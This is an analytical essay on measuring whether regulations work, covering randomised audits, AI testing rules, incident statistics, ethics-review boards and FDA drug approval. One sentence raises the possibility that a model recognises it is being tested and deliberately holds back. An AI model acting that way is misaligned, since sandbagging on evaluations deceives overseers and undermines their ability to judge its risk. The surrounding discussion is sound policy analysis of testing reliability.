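If a lottery decides who gets an audit, the audited and unaudited groups should differ only by chance and by the audit itself. The Gujarat study was such an experiment, with 473 plants. For half of them, the researchers assigned the auditor at random, paid a flat fee from a central pool, told auditors that technicians would recheck a fifth of the readings, and in the second year tied pay to accuracy. Auditors of these plants were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass. Pollution also fell, mostly at the dirtiest plants, so in this case a better audit led to a better outcome. Because the four changes were made together, Duflo and colleagues could not separate their effects by experiment.

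Studies of American workplace safety inspections show how much data it can take to tell whether a rule worked. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4 percent, with a plausible range of about 2 to 18 percent. The same three researchers then studied a federal programme covering 13,251 workplaces. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary from the foundation that supported the work, being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3 percent, a result that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. A fifth of the chosen workplaces were never inspected,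 and 24 percent of the others were inspected within the next three years, which made an effect harder to detect.

Suppose a lottery gave three of the six signatories to the White House accord a stricter audit. There are only 20 ways to pick three companies out of six, so even the most convincing possible result, in which all three audited companies did better than the other three, would have a 1 in 20 chance of happening by luck. The companies would also influence each other, since they hire each other's staff and fix flaws that others have published.

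Researchers can get more data by randomising an AI agent's runs instead of companies, since one developer has thousands of runs. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) developed a way to insert checks, such as verification or screening, at random points while an agent is working. Researchers can then estimate whether a check improves the final result, which a fixed benchmark cannot show. An experiment like this could test one part of a rule, such as a requirement to monitor agents in a certain way, but not whether the legal requirement makes companies monitor them well.

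Other trials randomise people. In a human uplift study, some participants get an AI model and others don't, and researchers measure how much better the first group does at a task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for such trials under five principles:

- the measure must capture the ability of interest, rather than something easy to score
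- AI access, and not something else, must explain the difference between the groups
- the researchers must state which people, tasks and models the result applies to
- the statistics must be strong enough for the claim
- outsiders must be able to see what the researchers did and repeat the analysis

The guidelines also list ways AI can ruin a trial that would be sound in another field. Participants in the control group may use a chatbot on their own, colleagues in the two groups may share what they learn, and the developer may update the model during the trial. Researchers should therefore fix the model version in advance and check which tools each participant used.

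For new causal claims, the guidelines set a significance threshold of 0.005, a tenth of the usual 0.05. The six-company lottery could never produce a significant result by that standard, and a lottery with an even split would need at least ten companies to do so. Uplift trials are more feasible and can make a surrogate more credible, for example by showing whether a model's high score on a biology test means that it helps a novice do more in a laboratory. But they randomise access to AI, not exposure to a rule, so they cannot directly show what the rule did.

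### Simulating a rule

When evaluators can't run a real-world experiment, they can run one in a simulation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers over 40 rounds, each representing about a month. Language models made the decisions of the companies, funders and regulator in some runs, and simple rules made them in others.

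The researchers changed one thing at a time about how the evaluator worked. Their main experiment compared public benchmarks with private ones, where the evaluator hides the questions and how much each skill counts toward the score. People usually expect hidden tests to be harder for companies to game. The researchers measured gaming by the gap between a company's score and how well its model served the customers who cared about the skills tested.

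Making the benchmarks private shrank the gap on 10 of 13 and widened it on three. One of the three was a test of clinical reasoning, which mostly measures medical knowledge. The private version gave more weight to general reasoning, where the companies were already strong because other benchmarks rewarded it. Their scores rose, but patients and doctors in the simulation were no better served. This pattern disappeared when the private version kept the public version's weights. In runs where simple rules made the decisions, private testing also no longer widened the gap on the clinical and legal tests when the simulation started from a different set of benchmarks.

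The finding is useful mainly as a warning that a sensible reform can backfire in some places, and Dave and colleagues present it that way. They call the simulation a source of hypotheses and write that it "predicts no real market". It calculates customer satisfaction from assumed needs and does not measure physical or financial harm. They describe how to add mandatory disclosure and audits of safety commitments, which would be much closer to a testing rule, but they have not run those cases.

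Simulations are biased by their builders' assumptions, including how a company reacts to a fine. For simulated online communities, *From Plausible to Causal* (2026) proposes running each scenario with and without the policy from the same starting point, repeating this enough times to measure the uncertainty, and calibrating the simulation. Simulations are easier to use for narrowing down a list of policies. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) describes a search through many possible policies, with adjustable weights for harm reduction, cost and public participation, to find those that deserve a closer look.

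### Rare disasters and small counts

Suppose companies have released 30 frontier models under a testing rule and none has caused a disaster. The rule of three gives a quick estimate of how high the disaster rate could plausibly still be. If something has not happened in n tries, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n, which here is 10 percent per release. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons who reported operations without complications.

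After 30 releases without a disaster, the upper limit on the risk per release is 3/30, or 10 percent. If every release had a 10 percent chance of disaster, 30 in a row would go well about 4 percent of the time (0.9^30). At a 5 percent chance they would go well 21 percent of the time, and at 2 percent more than half the time. A clean record of 30 releases therefore can't show whether a rule cut the risk from 5 percent to 2 percent. Lowering the limit to 1 percent would take 300 releases without a disaster, and the early ones would be weak evidence about the later ones because the models would be so different.

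The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm, how many people it followed, and for how long. The length of follow-up matters for AI models too, because a model released last month may have helped someone with a plan that will take a year to carry out.

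More frequent harms are easier to study, but their yearly counts still vary by chance. Suppose reported incidents fall by half, from 10 in the year before a rule to 5 in the year after. If nothing had changed, each of the 15 incidents would have been equally likely to occur in either year, and 5 or fewer would land in the second year about 15 percent of the time. A gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 30 percent of the time.

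A fall from 20 incidents to 10 would happen by chance about 5 percent of the time, and a fall from 40 to 20 less than 1 percent. An evaluator who sees 10 incidents a year could reach 40 by comparing the four years before the rule with the four years after it, but eight years is a very long time in AI. Incidents also come in clusters, because attackers may use one flaw against many victims, so real counts vary more than they would if incidents were independent.

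### Why a good rule can raise the count

A rule that requires companies to report incidents changes how many incidents are reported as well as how many occur. Suppose there are 40 serious incidents a year and companies disclose a quarter of them, so the public hears of 10. A new rule prevents 10 incidents and makes companies report 80 percent of the rest. The next year there are 30 incidents and the public hears of 24. Incidents have fallen by a quarter, but the number reported has more than doubled.

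SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, so recorded incidents could easily rise even if actual incidents don't, which would make the law look ineffective. If a rule instead punishes a company whenever it admits to an incident, companies may admit to fewer, which will make the rule look effective.

Drug regulators' guidance advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how often a side effect occurs, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends comparing the number of reported cases with the number expected among the drug's users at the condition's normal rate, to judge whether there are more cases than chance would produce. The analyst then repeats the calculation with up to ten times as many cases, to allow for unreported ones. For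 AI, there are no agreed figures for either the normal rate or the amount of use.

Evaluators can partly correct for changes in incident reporting. They can track incidents so severe that they would become public under any rule, such as a hospital shutting down. They can survey a random sample of companies or victims to estimate what share of incidents gets reported. They can also list newly reportable types of incident separately, so that a broader definition doesn't look like a rise in harm. These methods work much better if someone starts collecting the data before the rule takes effect.

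### False alarms and false clearances

Errors in the tests further complicate testing rules, because a false alarm holds back a safe model and a false clearance lets a dangerous one through.

Suppose one model in 100 is dangerous, and a test catches 90 percent of dangerous models but also flags 10 percent of safe ones. Among 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
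| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Cleared | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 108 flagged models, or about 8 percent, are dangerous. Most people expect a much higher figure from a test that is right 90 percent of the time. The figure is low because safe models are so common that the 10 percent of them wrongly flagged far outnumber the 90 percent of dangerous models correctly flagged.

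Catching every dangerous model would raise the share of flagged models that are dangerous only from 8 percent to 9 percent. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10 percent to 1 percent would raise it to 48 percent. If one model in 10 were dangerous, the same test would give a share of 50 percent. A flagged model is still eight times as likely to be dangerous as an untested one, so a flag is a good reason to test again but a weak reason for a permanent ban.

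*Beyond Simulations* (2026) gives a real example from a mental-health chatbot. An AI judge screened 600 conversations for signs of suicide or self-injury. It flagged all six that clinicians confirmed and wrongly flagged five of the other 594, so only six of its 11 flags were correct. That was acceptable because a clinician would review each flag, and a missed case would be far worse than an unnecessary review.

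In the table, a model that passes has a 1 in 892 chance of being dangerous. This assumes the test catches 90 percent of dangerous models, but the actual rate is very hard to know for AI tests. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. In one security test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of the software flaws of a certain type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. Someone who relied on the first result would have cleared a model that had the ability they were testing for.

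Kaur recommends trying the test on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability, and publishing how often the test finds it. Almost no company publishes that rate. The rate would overstate the test's reliability if the new model recognises that it is being tested and holds back.

Passing a test with many questions can also be weak evidence that a model is safe enough for millions of people to use. By the rule of three, a model that gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts may still give them up to about 0.6 percent of the time. A model that gives a harmful answer to one in 1,000 prompts would get through all 520 without one 59 percent of the time.

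### When to hold a model back

The usual decision rule is to hold a model back if the probability of danger, times the harm that holding it back would avoid, is greater than the cost of the delay:

p × H > C

Take the flagged model from the table, with an 8.3 percent chance of being dangerous. Suppose that holding back a dangerous model would avoid $1 billion in harm and that the delay costs $50 million in lost benefits to users and the company. The expected harm avoided is $83 million, so the model should wait. Changing one input at a time gives different answers:

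| Case | Probability of danger | Harm avoided if dangerous | Expected harm avoided | Cost of delay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged model | 8.3% | $1 billion | $83 million | $50 million | Hold |
| Test flags only 5% of safe models | 15.4% | $1 billion | $154 million | $50 million | Hold |
| Only one model in 200 is dangerous | 4.3% | $1 billion | $43 million | $50 million | Release |
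| Delay avoids half as much harm | 8.3% | $500 million | $42 million | $50 million | Release |
| Delay costs twice as much | 8.3% | $1 billion | $83 million | $100 million | Release |
| Model passed the test | 0.11% | $1 billion | $1 million | $50 million | Release |
| Model passed, but the harm is far larger | 0.11% | $100 billion | $112 million | $50 million | Hold |

If a delay costs $50 million, this test changes the decision only when the harm avoided is between $600 million and about $45 billion. Even a flagged model should go ahead if the harm is smaller, and even a model that passed should wait if it is larger. Anyone worried about harms above that range needs a much better test or other evidence of safety.

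Kaur uses a slightly different version, which compares how bad it is to release an unsafe model with how bad it is to delay a safe one. Suppose a regulator thinks the first is 100 times worse and starts with 50-50 odds that the model is acceptable. If an unacceptable model gives harmful answers to 1 percent of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5 percent, the regulator needs 915 prompts without a harmful answer to approve the model. If the rates are 0.01 percent and 0.005 percent, it needs 92,097. But if the regulator starts out believing that only one model in 100 is unacceptable, the same formula requires almost no testing. The starting belief, which is often a guess, can therefore matter more than the test.

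Using the worst plausible risk as a precaution can lead to poor decisions. After 30 releases without a disaster, the rule of three puts that risk at 10 percent. In the example above, using this figure would mean holding back every model indefinitely, since 10 percent of $1 billion is more than $50 million. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using upper limits in later calculations can backfire. They recommend using everything known about the risk, including the full range of uncertainty, to reach an honest estimate.

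The harm a testing rule prevents is easy to overestimate. A dangerous model released 30 days late is still dangerous unless someone uses that time to fix it or protect its likely targets. Attackers may also get a similar ability elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this for companies deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the files needed to run it. Withholding a model only delays people who have no substitute. In the paper's baseline case, sophisticated attackers find a substitute after about 13 months on average, for example by theft or from a foreign competitor, while ordinary defenders take about 17. These figures are assumptions, but they show how a delay could give attackers the ability before defenders have it.

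In Commey's model, each of the four release policies comes out best under some assumptions, and Commey does not conclude that companies should release everything. Casual attackers usually have no substitute, so a delay stops them, and nobody can recall published weights. Giving defenders early access can also help, but only if they finish protecting themselves before attackers find a substitute and before the public release.

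The same arithmetic works for a whole rule. Suppose a rule holds back all 108 flagged models in the earlier table. It avoids $9 billion in harm from the nine dangerous ones and costs $5.4 billion in delays, for a net gain of $3.6 billion. The rule is worth having as long as each of the 1,000 tests costs less than $3.6 million. If only one model in 200 is dangerous, the rule avoids $4.5 billion in harm and costs $5.2 billion in delays, a net loss even before counting the cost of the tests.

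An evaluator would like to know what share of models is dangerous, but a strict rule makes that harder to find out. If the rule works, the flagged models never reach the public, so nobody sees which of them would have caused harm. The evaluator would have to test the flagged models further or watch what happens when similar models are released elsewhere.

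## Have research-ethics boards been shown to protect people?

The United States has required ethics review for much of its medical research since the 1970s, long enough to find out whether the review works. Institutional review boards, which carry out this review, can approve a researcher's plan, ask for changes or refuse it. About 2,300 boards operate in the country, most of them at universities, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. The abuses that led to the boards are well documented, but it is much harder to say how many abuses the boards have prevented since.

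### How review became compulsory

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, wrote guidelines in 1953 to protect patients in its own research hospital. SACHRP (2023), a committee that advises the US health department (HHS) on research with human participants, describes what followed. In 1966, NIH extended its policy to the institutions it funded, and in 1974 the department turned the policy into a regulation. The same year, in response to the Tuskegee study, Congress passed the National Research Act, which required institutions applying for the department's research grants to set up ethics boards. In 1991, fifteen federal agencies adopted a shared version of the regulations, the Common Rule, which puts the principles of the Belmont Report into practice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules, which also cover privately funded trials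 of drugs and medical devices.

Enforcement became much stricter in the late 1990s. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants to reform the boards, attributes this to a series of scandals. In 1996, Nicole Wan died in a University of Rochester study after researchers accidentally gave her a lethal dose of an anaesthetic. In 1999, Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene-therapy trial whose known risks the researchers had not fully explained to him. From 1998 to 2002, HHS halted or limited federal research at eight leading institutions, including Duke and Johns Hopkins, because their boards had not followed the regulations. Its inspectors concentrated on documentation, and universities hired full-time compliance staff to manage the paperwork.

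Both deaths happened when boards were already required. The boards may have been too lax, or a committee that reads plans in advance may be able to do little about a mistaken dose. The government acted on the first explanation without testing it against the second.

### What studies of the boards have measured

Abbott and Grady (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, searched for every empirical study of American boards and found 43. These studies showed who sits on the boards, how long reviews take and how differently boards treat the same study. They did not show whether the boards made research safer, because they had hardly examined what happened to participants.

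A later and broader search, *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls et al., 2015), had much the same result. It found 198 papers, of which 147 examined administrative processes, 103 reported the views of board members, and only seven studied research participants.

In *Some reflections on evaluating institutional review board effectiveness* (2015), the bioethicist David Resnik argued that more research on staffing, review times and consistency will never show whether boards work unless researchers also collect data on participants' welfare and rights. He suggested randomised trials, or studies that follow groups of participants over time.

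Lidz and colleagues observed 20 ethics-board panels at 10 large medical institutions as they reviewed 104 studies, according to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88 percent of cases. Half of the reviews did not compare the study's risks with its benefits, although the Common Rule requires boards to weigh them. For studies with more than minimal risk, 21 percent of reviews did not discuss ways to reduce it. Members may have skipped these topics because they had read the plan beforehand and seen nothing to discuss. Nobody checked whether participants understood the rewritten forms any better.

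Ethics committees' letters to researchers offer indirect evidence of benefit. *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* (Hunter, 2015) cites a study of such letters that suggests the committees did catch potential harms, though mostly minor ones. Catching these is a benefit only if the committee was right about them. When one study ran in five countries, the New Zealand committee caused far more trouble than the others. Its critics thought it overzealous, but it could equally have been the only one to spot the risks.

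### Why the government could not answer the question

The FDA and HHS's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) both inspect boards. From 2010 to 2021, the FDA averaged 133 inspections a year and OHRP averaged seven, which is less than 1 percent of the boards it oversees. Inspectors check whether a board follows the regulations, and the FDA most often cited inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. The Government Accountability Office found that neither agency had assessed how well the boards protect people.

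HHS's inspector general recommended work on performance measures in 1998, and a presidential commission made a similar recommendation in 2011. When officials revised the Common Rule, they considered a central database of injuries and other bad events among participants, which they could have used to compare boards. They dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that the numbers would mean much. Their doubts were reasonable, because a board that reviews cancer trials would look far more dangerous than one that reviews surveys.

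GAO accepts that the question is difficult. Nobody has a validated measure of how well a board protects people. A participant's safety also depends on the sponsor, the institution and the research staff, so it is hard to isolate the board's contribution. It isn't clear how a review is supposed to protect participants, and there is little money to study the question.

Experts have suggested indirect measures of how well boards protect people, such as auditing meetings, asking participants whether they feel protected, and sending boards mock studies to see if they notice the ethical problems. Mock studies would at least measure how often boards approve studies they should reject. GAO tried something similar and reported in 2009 that one of three independent boards it contacted had approved a study of a fictitious medical device. A sample of three is too small to estimate an error rate, but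 the agencies could repeat the test with hundreds of boards.

HHS then asked its advisory committee, SACHRP, what effectiveness means and how to measure it. SACHRP replied in October 2023, favouring existing standards: inspections, accreditation and training. The committee admitted that these are "proxies", and called staff training "a surrogate endpoint, not a true measure of outcomes and effectiveness". It wanted more money for inspections in the short term and research grants to develop better measures later.

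SACHRP considered judging the boards by how much harm they prevent. It wrote that, from anecdotal evidence, the old abuses seem to have stopped or become less common. But investigators are also better educated now and medicine is more open, so the committee could not tell how much of the improvement came from the boards. It saw no good way to separate the causes without a randomised trial or something like it.

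A trial that randomly assigned studies to light or full ethics review would have to be very large. Suppose one participant in 1,000 suffers a serious avoidable injury under light review, and full review cuts that to one in 2,000. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 47,000 participants in each group. For comparison, GAO notes that about 38,000 people took part in all the trials behind the 50 new therapies that the FDA's main drug centre approved in 2021. The ethics-review trial would need even more than 47,000 per group, because it would assign whole studies rather than individuals, and participants in the same study face similar risks.

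Avoided harm is also an incomplete standard, as the SUPPORT trial shows. Between 2004 and 2009, doctors at 22 American sites randomly assigned premature babies to a lower or a higher range of blood oxygen, both within accepted guidelines. They wanted to know which range caused less of an eye disease that can lead to blindness. The babies with lower oxygen had less eye disease, but significantly more of them died. The American Academy of Pediatrics then changed its guidelines to favour higher oxygen.

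In 2013, OHRP concluded that the board at the lead university had approved consent forms that left out foreseeable risks, including death. Better forms would have told parents what they were agreeing to, but would not have made either oxygen range safer. The trial probably saved babies born later, so someone who only counts deaths could rate the board's decision a success despite what anyone who cares about consent would call a serious failure.

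### The case that delay kills

Some researchers who run trials argue that ethics review causes deaths by delaying new treatments. Christie, Gabriel and Dear (2007), in *Adverse effects of a multicentre system for ethics approval*, surveyed the 15 centres in one Australian cancer trial, each of which had to apply to its own ethics committee. On average, an application took 12 hours to prepare and the final answer came after 70 days. Most centres said the effort limited how many other trials they could join.

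They then estimated the deaths from this delay. About 36,000 Australians die of cancer each year, and survival improves by about 1 percent annually, so a year's progress saves about 360 people. If trials produce this progress and ethics review delays every trial by two months, patients are always two months behind the treatment they could have had. That is a sixth of a year's progress, or about 60 deaths a year.

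Several of these steps are doubtful. The two-month delay comes from a single trial. Some of the improvement in survival must come from other causes, such as earlier diagnosis, and some comes from research abroad that Australian committees don't review. If Australian trials account for a quarter of the improvement, the estimate falls to 15 deaths. But a new drug usually goes through three phases of trials with a review before each, and three two-month delays would raise the original estimate to 180 deaths.

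Simon Whitney, a physician, and Carl Schneider, a law professor, developed a more careful method in 2011 and applied it to ISIS-2, a trial that enrolled about 17,200 heart-attack patients in 16 countries between 1985 and 1987. The trial tested aspirin and streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots. Together, the drugs cut deaths from heart and blood-vessel disease in the first five weeks by 42 percent.

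Britain enrolled about 6,000 patients and the United States only 400. British doctors could get consent by mentioning that the patient would be taking part in research, while Americans had to sign a 1,750-word form. Rory Collins, one of the trial's leaders, blamed the American consent rules for delaying the result and estimated that they had caused at least a few thousand unnecessary deaths worldwide. Whitney and Schneider refined the calculation for the United States alone:

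deaths = eligible patients per month × reduction in the risk of death × months of delay × increase in use

The four inputs were:

- 19,633 patients per month. American hospitals admitted 760,000 people with heart attacks in 1987, and doctors could have given about 31 percent of them a clot-dissolving drug.
- A 5.6 percentage-point reduction in the risk of death, or between five and six lives saved for every 100 patients treated.
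- Eight months of delay. The United States enrolled 12 patients a month. If it had matched Britain's 177, the trial would have finished in about 25 months instead of 33.5.
- A 75 percentage-point increase in use. Doctors gave these drugs to at most 1 percent of eligible patients before the trial and to 76 percent by 1998.

The result is 6,538 deaths (the rounded figures above give closer to 6,600). Doctors adopted the treatment gradually, but the calculation can still use the 1998 level if the delay pushed the whole adoption curve back by eight months, because the total loss over the years then equals eight months of treatment at the final level.

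The answer depends heavily on how many patients American hospitals would have enrolled under looser consent rules. With the other inputs unchanged, the estimates are:

| Assumption about the delay | Months lost | Estimated American deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Collins's cautious figure | 6 | about 4,900 |
| US enrols as many patients as Britain | 8 | 6,538 |
| US enrols as many per head of population as Britain | 20 | about 16,300 |

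American cardiologists may have had other reasons for staying out of the trial. Whitney and Schneider accept that they cannot prove how much of the delay came from the consent rules. They also warn that few trials find such a large benefit for such a common disease, and that a full analysis would subtract the lives that regulation saves.

Later critics of ethics review have been less careful with the number, which is partly why Hunter wrote the reply in the Medical Journal of Australia. Hunter separates delay caused by a committee's procedures from delay caused by an ethical requirement, such as informed consent, which researchers ought to get even if no regulation forces them to. Most of the ISIS-2 delay came from asking patients for fuller consent, so Hunter argues that much of it should not be blamed on regulation.

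This is a strong objection to using ISIS-2 as evidence about slow committees. But if the American rules did delay the trial, people still died because of the consent requirement, and its defenders have to accept that. The two sides might also agree that patients deserve a real explanation but that someone having a heart attack doesn't need 1,750 words. The useful figure would then be how much more the long form delayed the trial than a short, honest one would have, which nobody has estimated.

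Hunter also objects to calculating the harm from delay one project at a time. Many trials find that a new treatment doesn't work, and Hunter says that delaying those trials causes no deaths. This is true for treatments not yet in use. But if doctors already give patients a useless or harmful treatment, a negative trial can also save lives, so delaying it can cause deaths.

Researchers also do other work while they wait for approval, so a delayed project does not mean less research gets done overall. In New South Wales, applications spent an average of 77 days in review in 2012. A delay of that length would have caused 2,087 deaths by the ISIS-2 method, but Hunter thinks the real loss is much smaller because of this other work.

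This argument is more convincing if researchers' time limits the pace of research, because other projects then move forward while one waits. But a trial often takes years because patients have to enrol and doctors have to follow them, and researchers can't shorten that by working on something else. An average project also wouldn't make up for a delay to one as valuable as ISIS-2. Hunter concedes that some delays probably do lead to deaths, and wants to abolish those that add little ethical value, such as delays from having many committees review the same study.

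### How strong is the evidence of burden?

Silberman and Kahn (2011) collected all the data they could find on the burden American boards place on researchers. The 52 studies showed that some boards were much more efficient than others, that waiting for approval sometimes delayed projects, and that boards reviewing identical plans asked for different and even competing revisions. The evidence was enough to conclude that the boards impose a burden, but not to estimate its size or base reforms on it. The exception was research at several sites, where review by several local boards was likely to be burdensome.

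Silberman and Kahn defined a burden as a cost that adds nothing to participants' protection. That is the right definition, but it means nobody can fully measure the burden without also measuring the protection. Twelve hours spent on an application are wasted if the board changes nothing useful, but well spent if it prevents a death. A research consortium based at the University of Pennsylvania describes the burdens as well studied and the benefits as neglected, partly because harms that happen are easier to document than harms that a board prevented. Silberman and Kahn's findings suggest that even the research on burdens mostly shows only that they exist.

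The finding about multiple boards influenced policy. Since 2018, NIH has required a single board for most multi-site studies it funds, and the Common Rule added a similar requirement in 2020. IFP cites a trial comparing flu vaccines in heart patients, in which sites relying on a central board got approval in an average of 81 days, compared with 121 for the others. The sites using the central board also reported more administrative work at first, and some repeated parts of the review locally. This comparison of approval times does not show whether participants were equally safe.

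### Critics and defenders in 2025 and 2026

In *Science Is the Thing* (2025), Morris, Jussim and colleagues accuse American boards of "Hyper-Protectionism" and argue that science now loses far more from the boards' caution than participants gain. Much of their evidence comes from experience. For example, in 2006 Morris asked a board for permission to be a subject in his own brain-imaging study so that his students could watch. The board asked how he would obtain consent from himself, and approved the plan only after the semester had ended.

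The Mudd Code is a proposed set of ten principles meant to make boards explain their decisions and justify their estimates of risk. In *Why we need to reform the IRB review process*, Morris supports the Belmont principles but objects to how universities enforce them. Yale hosted a debate on the code in June 2026, with the chair of a review board invited to respond. Critics' stories about boards make a good case that they sometimes waste time on trivial questions. But the stories were chosen to illustrate a problem, and a collection of disasters that boards had prevented would be just as selective.

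According to an Astral Codex Ten review of Whitney's later book, the stricter system since the 1990s probably prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands by blocking or slowing research. The first number is a guess, because there are no measurements, and the second depends on the kind of assumptions that Hunter disputes. Still, the gap is so wide that the system would do more harm than good even if both numbers were far off. That conclusion would be wrong if most of the delay came from consent requirements that people would want to keep anyway, or if fear of the boards stops researchers from proposing dangerous studies.

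IFP proposes letting federally funded researchers choose any qualified board, including independent ones that charge a fee. It describes a study of stored tissue samples that took 2.5 years to get through a university's process. An independent board said it would probably have needed about a week and charged $1,105. Competition would give boards a reason to work faster, but also to please the researchers who choose them. The same incentive led the factory auditors in Gujarat to report false readings.

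IFP replies that boards risk losing their right to operate if they fail a federal audit, and that there is no evidence that university boards are more ethical than independent ones. But federal audits are rare, as IFP recognises when it asks for more spot checks. According to GAO, 7 percent of FDA inspections of independent boards led to official action, compared with 4 percent for all boards. That difference is small and reflects compliance with the regulations, so it doesn't show which boards protect people better.

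Defenders of the system often don't rely on outcomes. When Whitney and Schneider published their estimate, *Human subjects research ethics protections should not be diluted*, in the religious magazine First Things (2011), replied that since Nuremberg, protecting research subjects has always mattered more than speed. For someone who regards consent as a duty, 6,538 deaths are a terrible consequence of doing the right thing. The appeal of this principle and the memory of Tuskegee help explain how boards could remain compulsory for half a century while nobody measured their benefits or harms.

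But the principle supports much less than the present system. A duty to get consent doesn't determine how long the form should be, whether 15 committees should review the same trial, or whether a researcher should need permission to switch to a new scanner. Researchers could compare different methods without giving up the duty. The same will be true of AI testing rules. A duty to test dangerous models could keep a badly designed test in force for decades if nobody collects evidence about the design.

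HHS plans to loosen the Common Rule with little more evidence than there was for tightening it. Avi Blizovsky (2026), writing for the Israeli science site Hayadan, reports that the department wants to exempt more low-risk studies from review, let researchers make minor changes to approved studies more easily, and clarify what counts as undue influence on a participant. HHS acknowledges that some research would get less oversight and that institutions might apply the changes differently. It has not published the full text of the new exemptions, and the plan is not yet a final rule.

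HHS argues that the current framework "no longer reflects the realities of modern research". Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, argues that the government has decided protections are too much trouble for the people running the experiments. Neither claim is a forecast of how many more participants would be harmed or how much sooner patients would get new treatments.

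HHS could find out by introducing the exemptions at some institutions before others, but it would first need reliable data on what the boards do now. GAO found 96 organisations that had reported the same number of studies for every board they ran. One had reported the combined total for its eight boards as the figure for each board. Some boards count exempt studies and others don't, so a rise in exemptions could look like a fall in research.

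## What did outcomes show about drug-approval rules?

Researchers have measured the results of drug approval far more thoroughly than those of ethics review. Since the 1970s they have estimated how many new drugs American rules kept off the market, how much health people gained from faster reviews, and how often the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to warn people about a drug after approving it. Some results suggest that the FDA is too strict and others that it is too lenient. Both can be true, because the right amount of caution depends on the disease.

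Under approval regulation, a company can't sell a product until a regulator has seen the results of required tests and approved the sale. Benamouzig and Carpenter, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, describe it as a minimum set of experiments combined with a possible veto by the state. Companies pay for a vast number of trials around the world because they can't earn anything from a new drug without approval.

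### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Around 1960, thousands of women in Europe who had taken the sedative thalidomide while pregnant gave birth to babies with severe deformities. The FDA had kept the drug off the American market under the law of the time, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe and gave the agency up to 180 days to block it. But some American doctors had received thalidomide for experiments, with little oversight.

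Congress was already considering a different problem. From 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver held hearings on companies that made small changes to existing drugs, patented them and sold them at high prices with exaggerated claims. A former medical director of a drug company testified that by the time doctors learned that a product didn't work, the company had two new ones to replace it. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) doubts that Congress would have acted on this problem without thalidomide.

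The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and removed the 180-day limit. Companies also had to submit their plans for human trials to the FDA, which could change or stop the trials. Only the control over trials had much to do with thalidomide. The efficacy requirement was meant to stop patients from wasting money on useless drugs, so judging the law only by the number of drug disasters would miss its main purpose.

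### What a company has to show

A company first studies a compound in the laboratory and in animals. In phase 1 it gives the drug to a small group of people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose and spot obvious side effects. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works in a larger group of people who have the disease. Phase 3 usually assigns hundreds or thousands of patients at random to either the drug or a placebo or an existing treatment. The sequence limits how many people take a drug while little is known about it. About 90 percent of drugs that enter human trials never reach approval, according to *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020).

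The company then submits an application, which can run to 100,000 pages. According to *Special FDA designations for drug development*, FDA reviewers consider how serious the disease is and what treatments exist, weigh the drug's benefits against its risks, and decide how to manage the remaining risks. The FDA approves a drug at particular doses, for particular uses and with particular warnings, so a rushed reviewer can make a good drug dangerous by missing a harmful interaction with another medicine.

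Even a large trial can't rule out rare side effects. If none of 3,000 patients has a certain reaction, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, by the rule of three. At that rate, the drug would harm 1,000 of every million people who took it.

### Fewer new drugs after 1962

American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To work out how much of the fall was due to the 1962 amendments, Peltzman assumed that companies want more drugs on offer when they expect the market to grow, and that each year they close part of the gap between the number they want and the number they have. He estimated this relationship from prescriptions, spending on doctors and the existing stock of drugs between 1948 and 1962, and projected it forward. He calculated that without the amendments companies would have introduced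 about 41 new drugs a year, about 25 more than they did, and he attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

If the 25 missing drugs were all useless, the law was working as intended. To find out, Peltzman estimated consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its buyers and what they pay for it, and checked the result against expert ratings of drugs. He concluded that patients lost far more by going without effective drugs than they saved by avoiding ineffective ones. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

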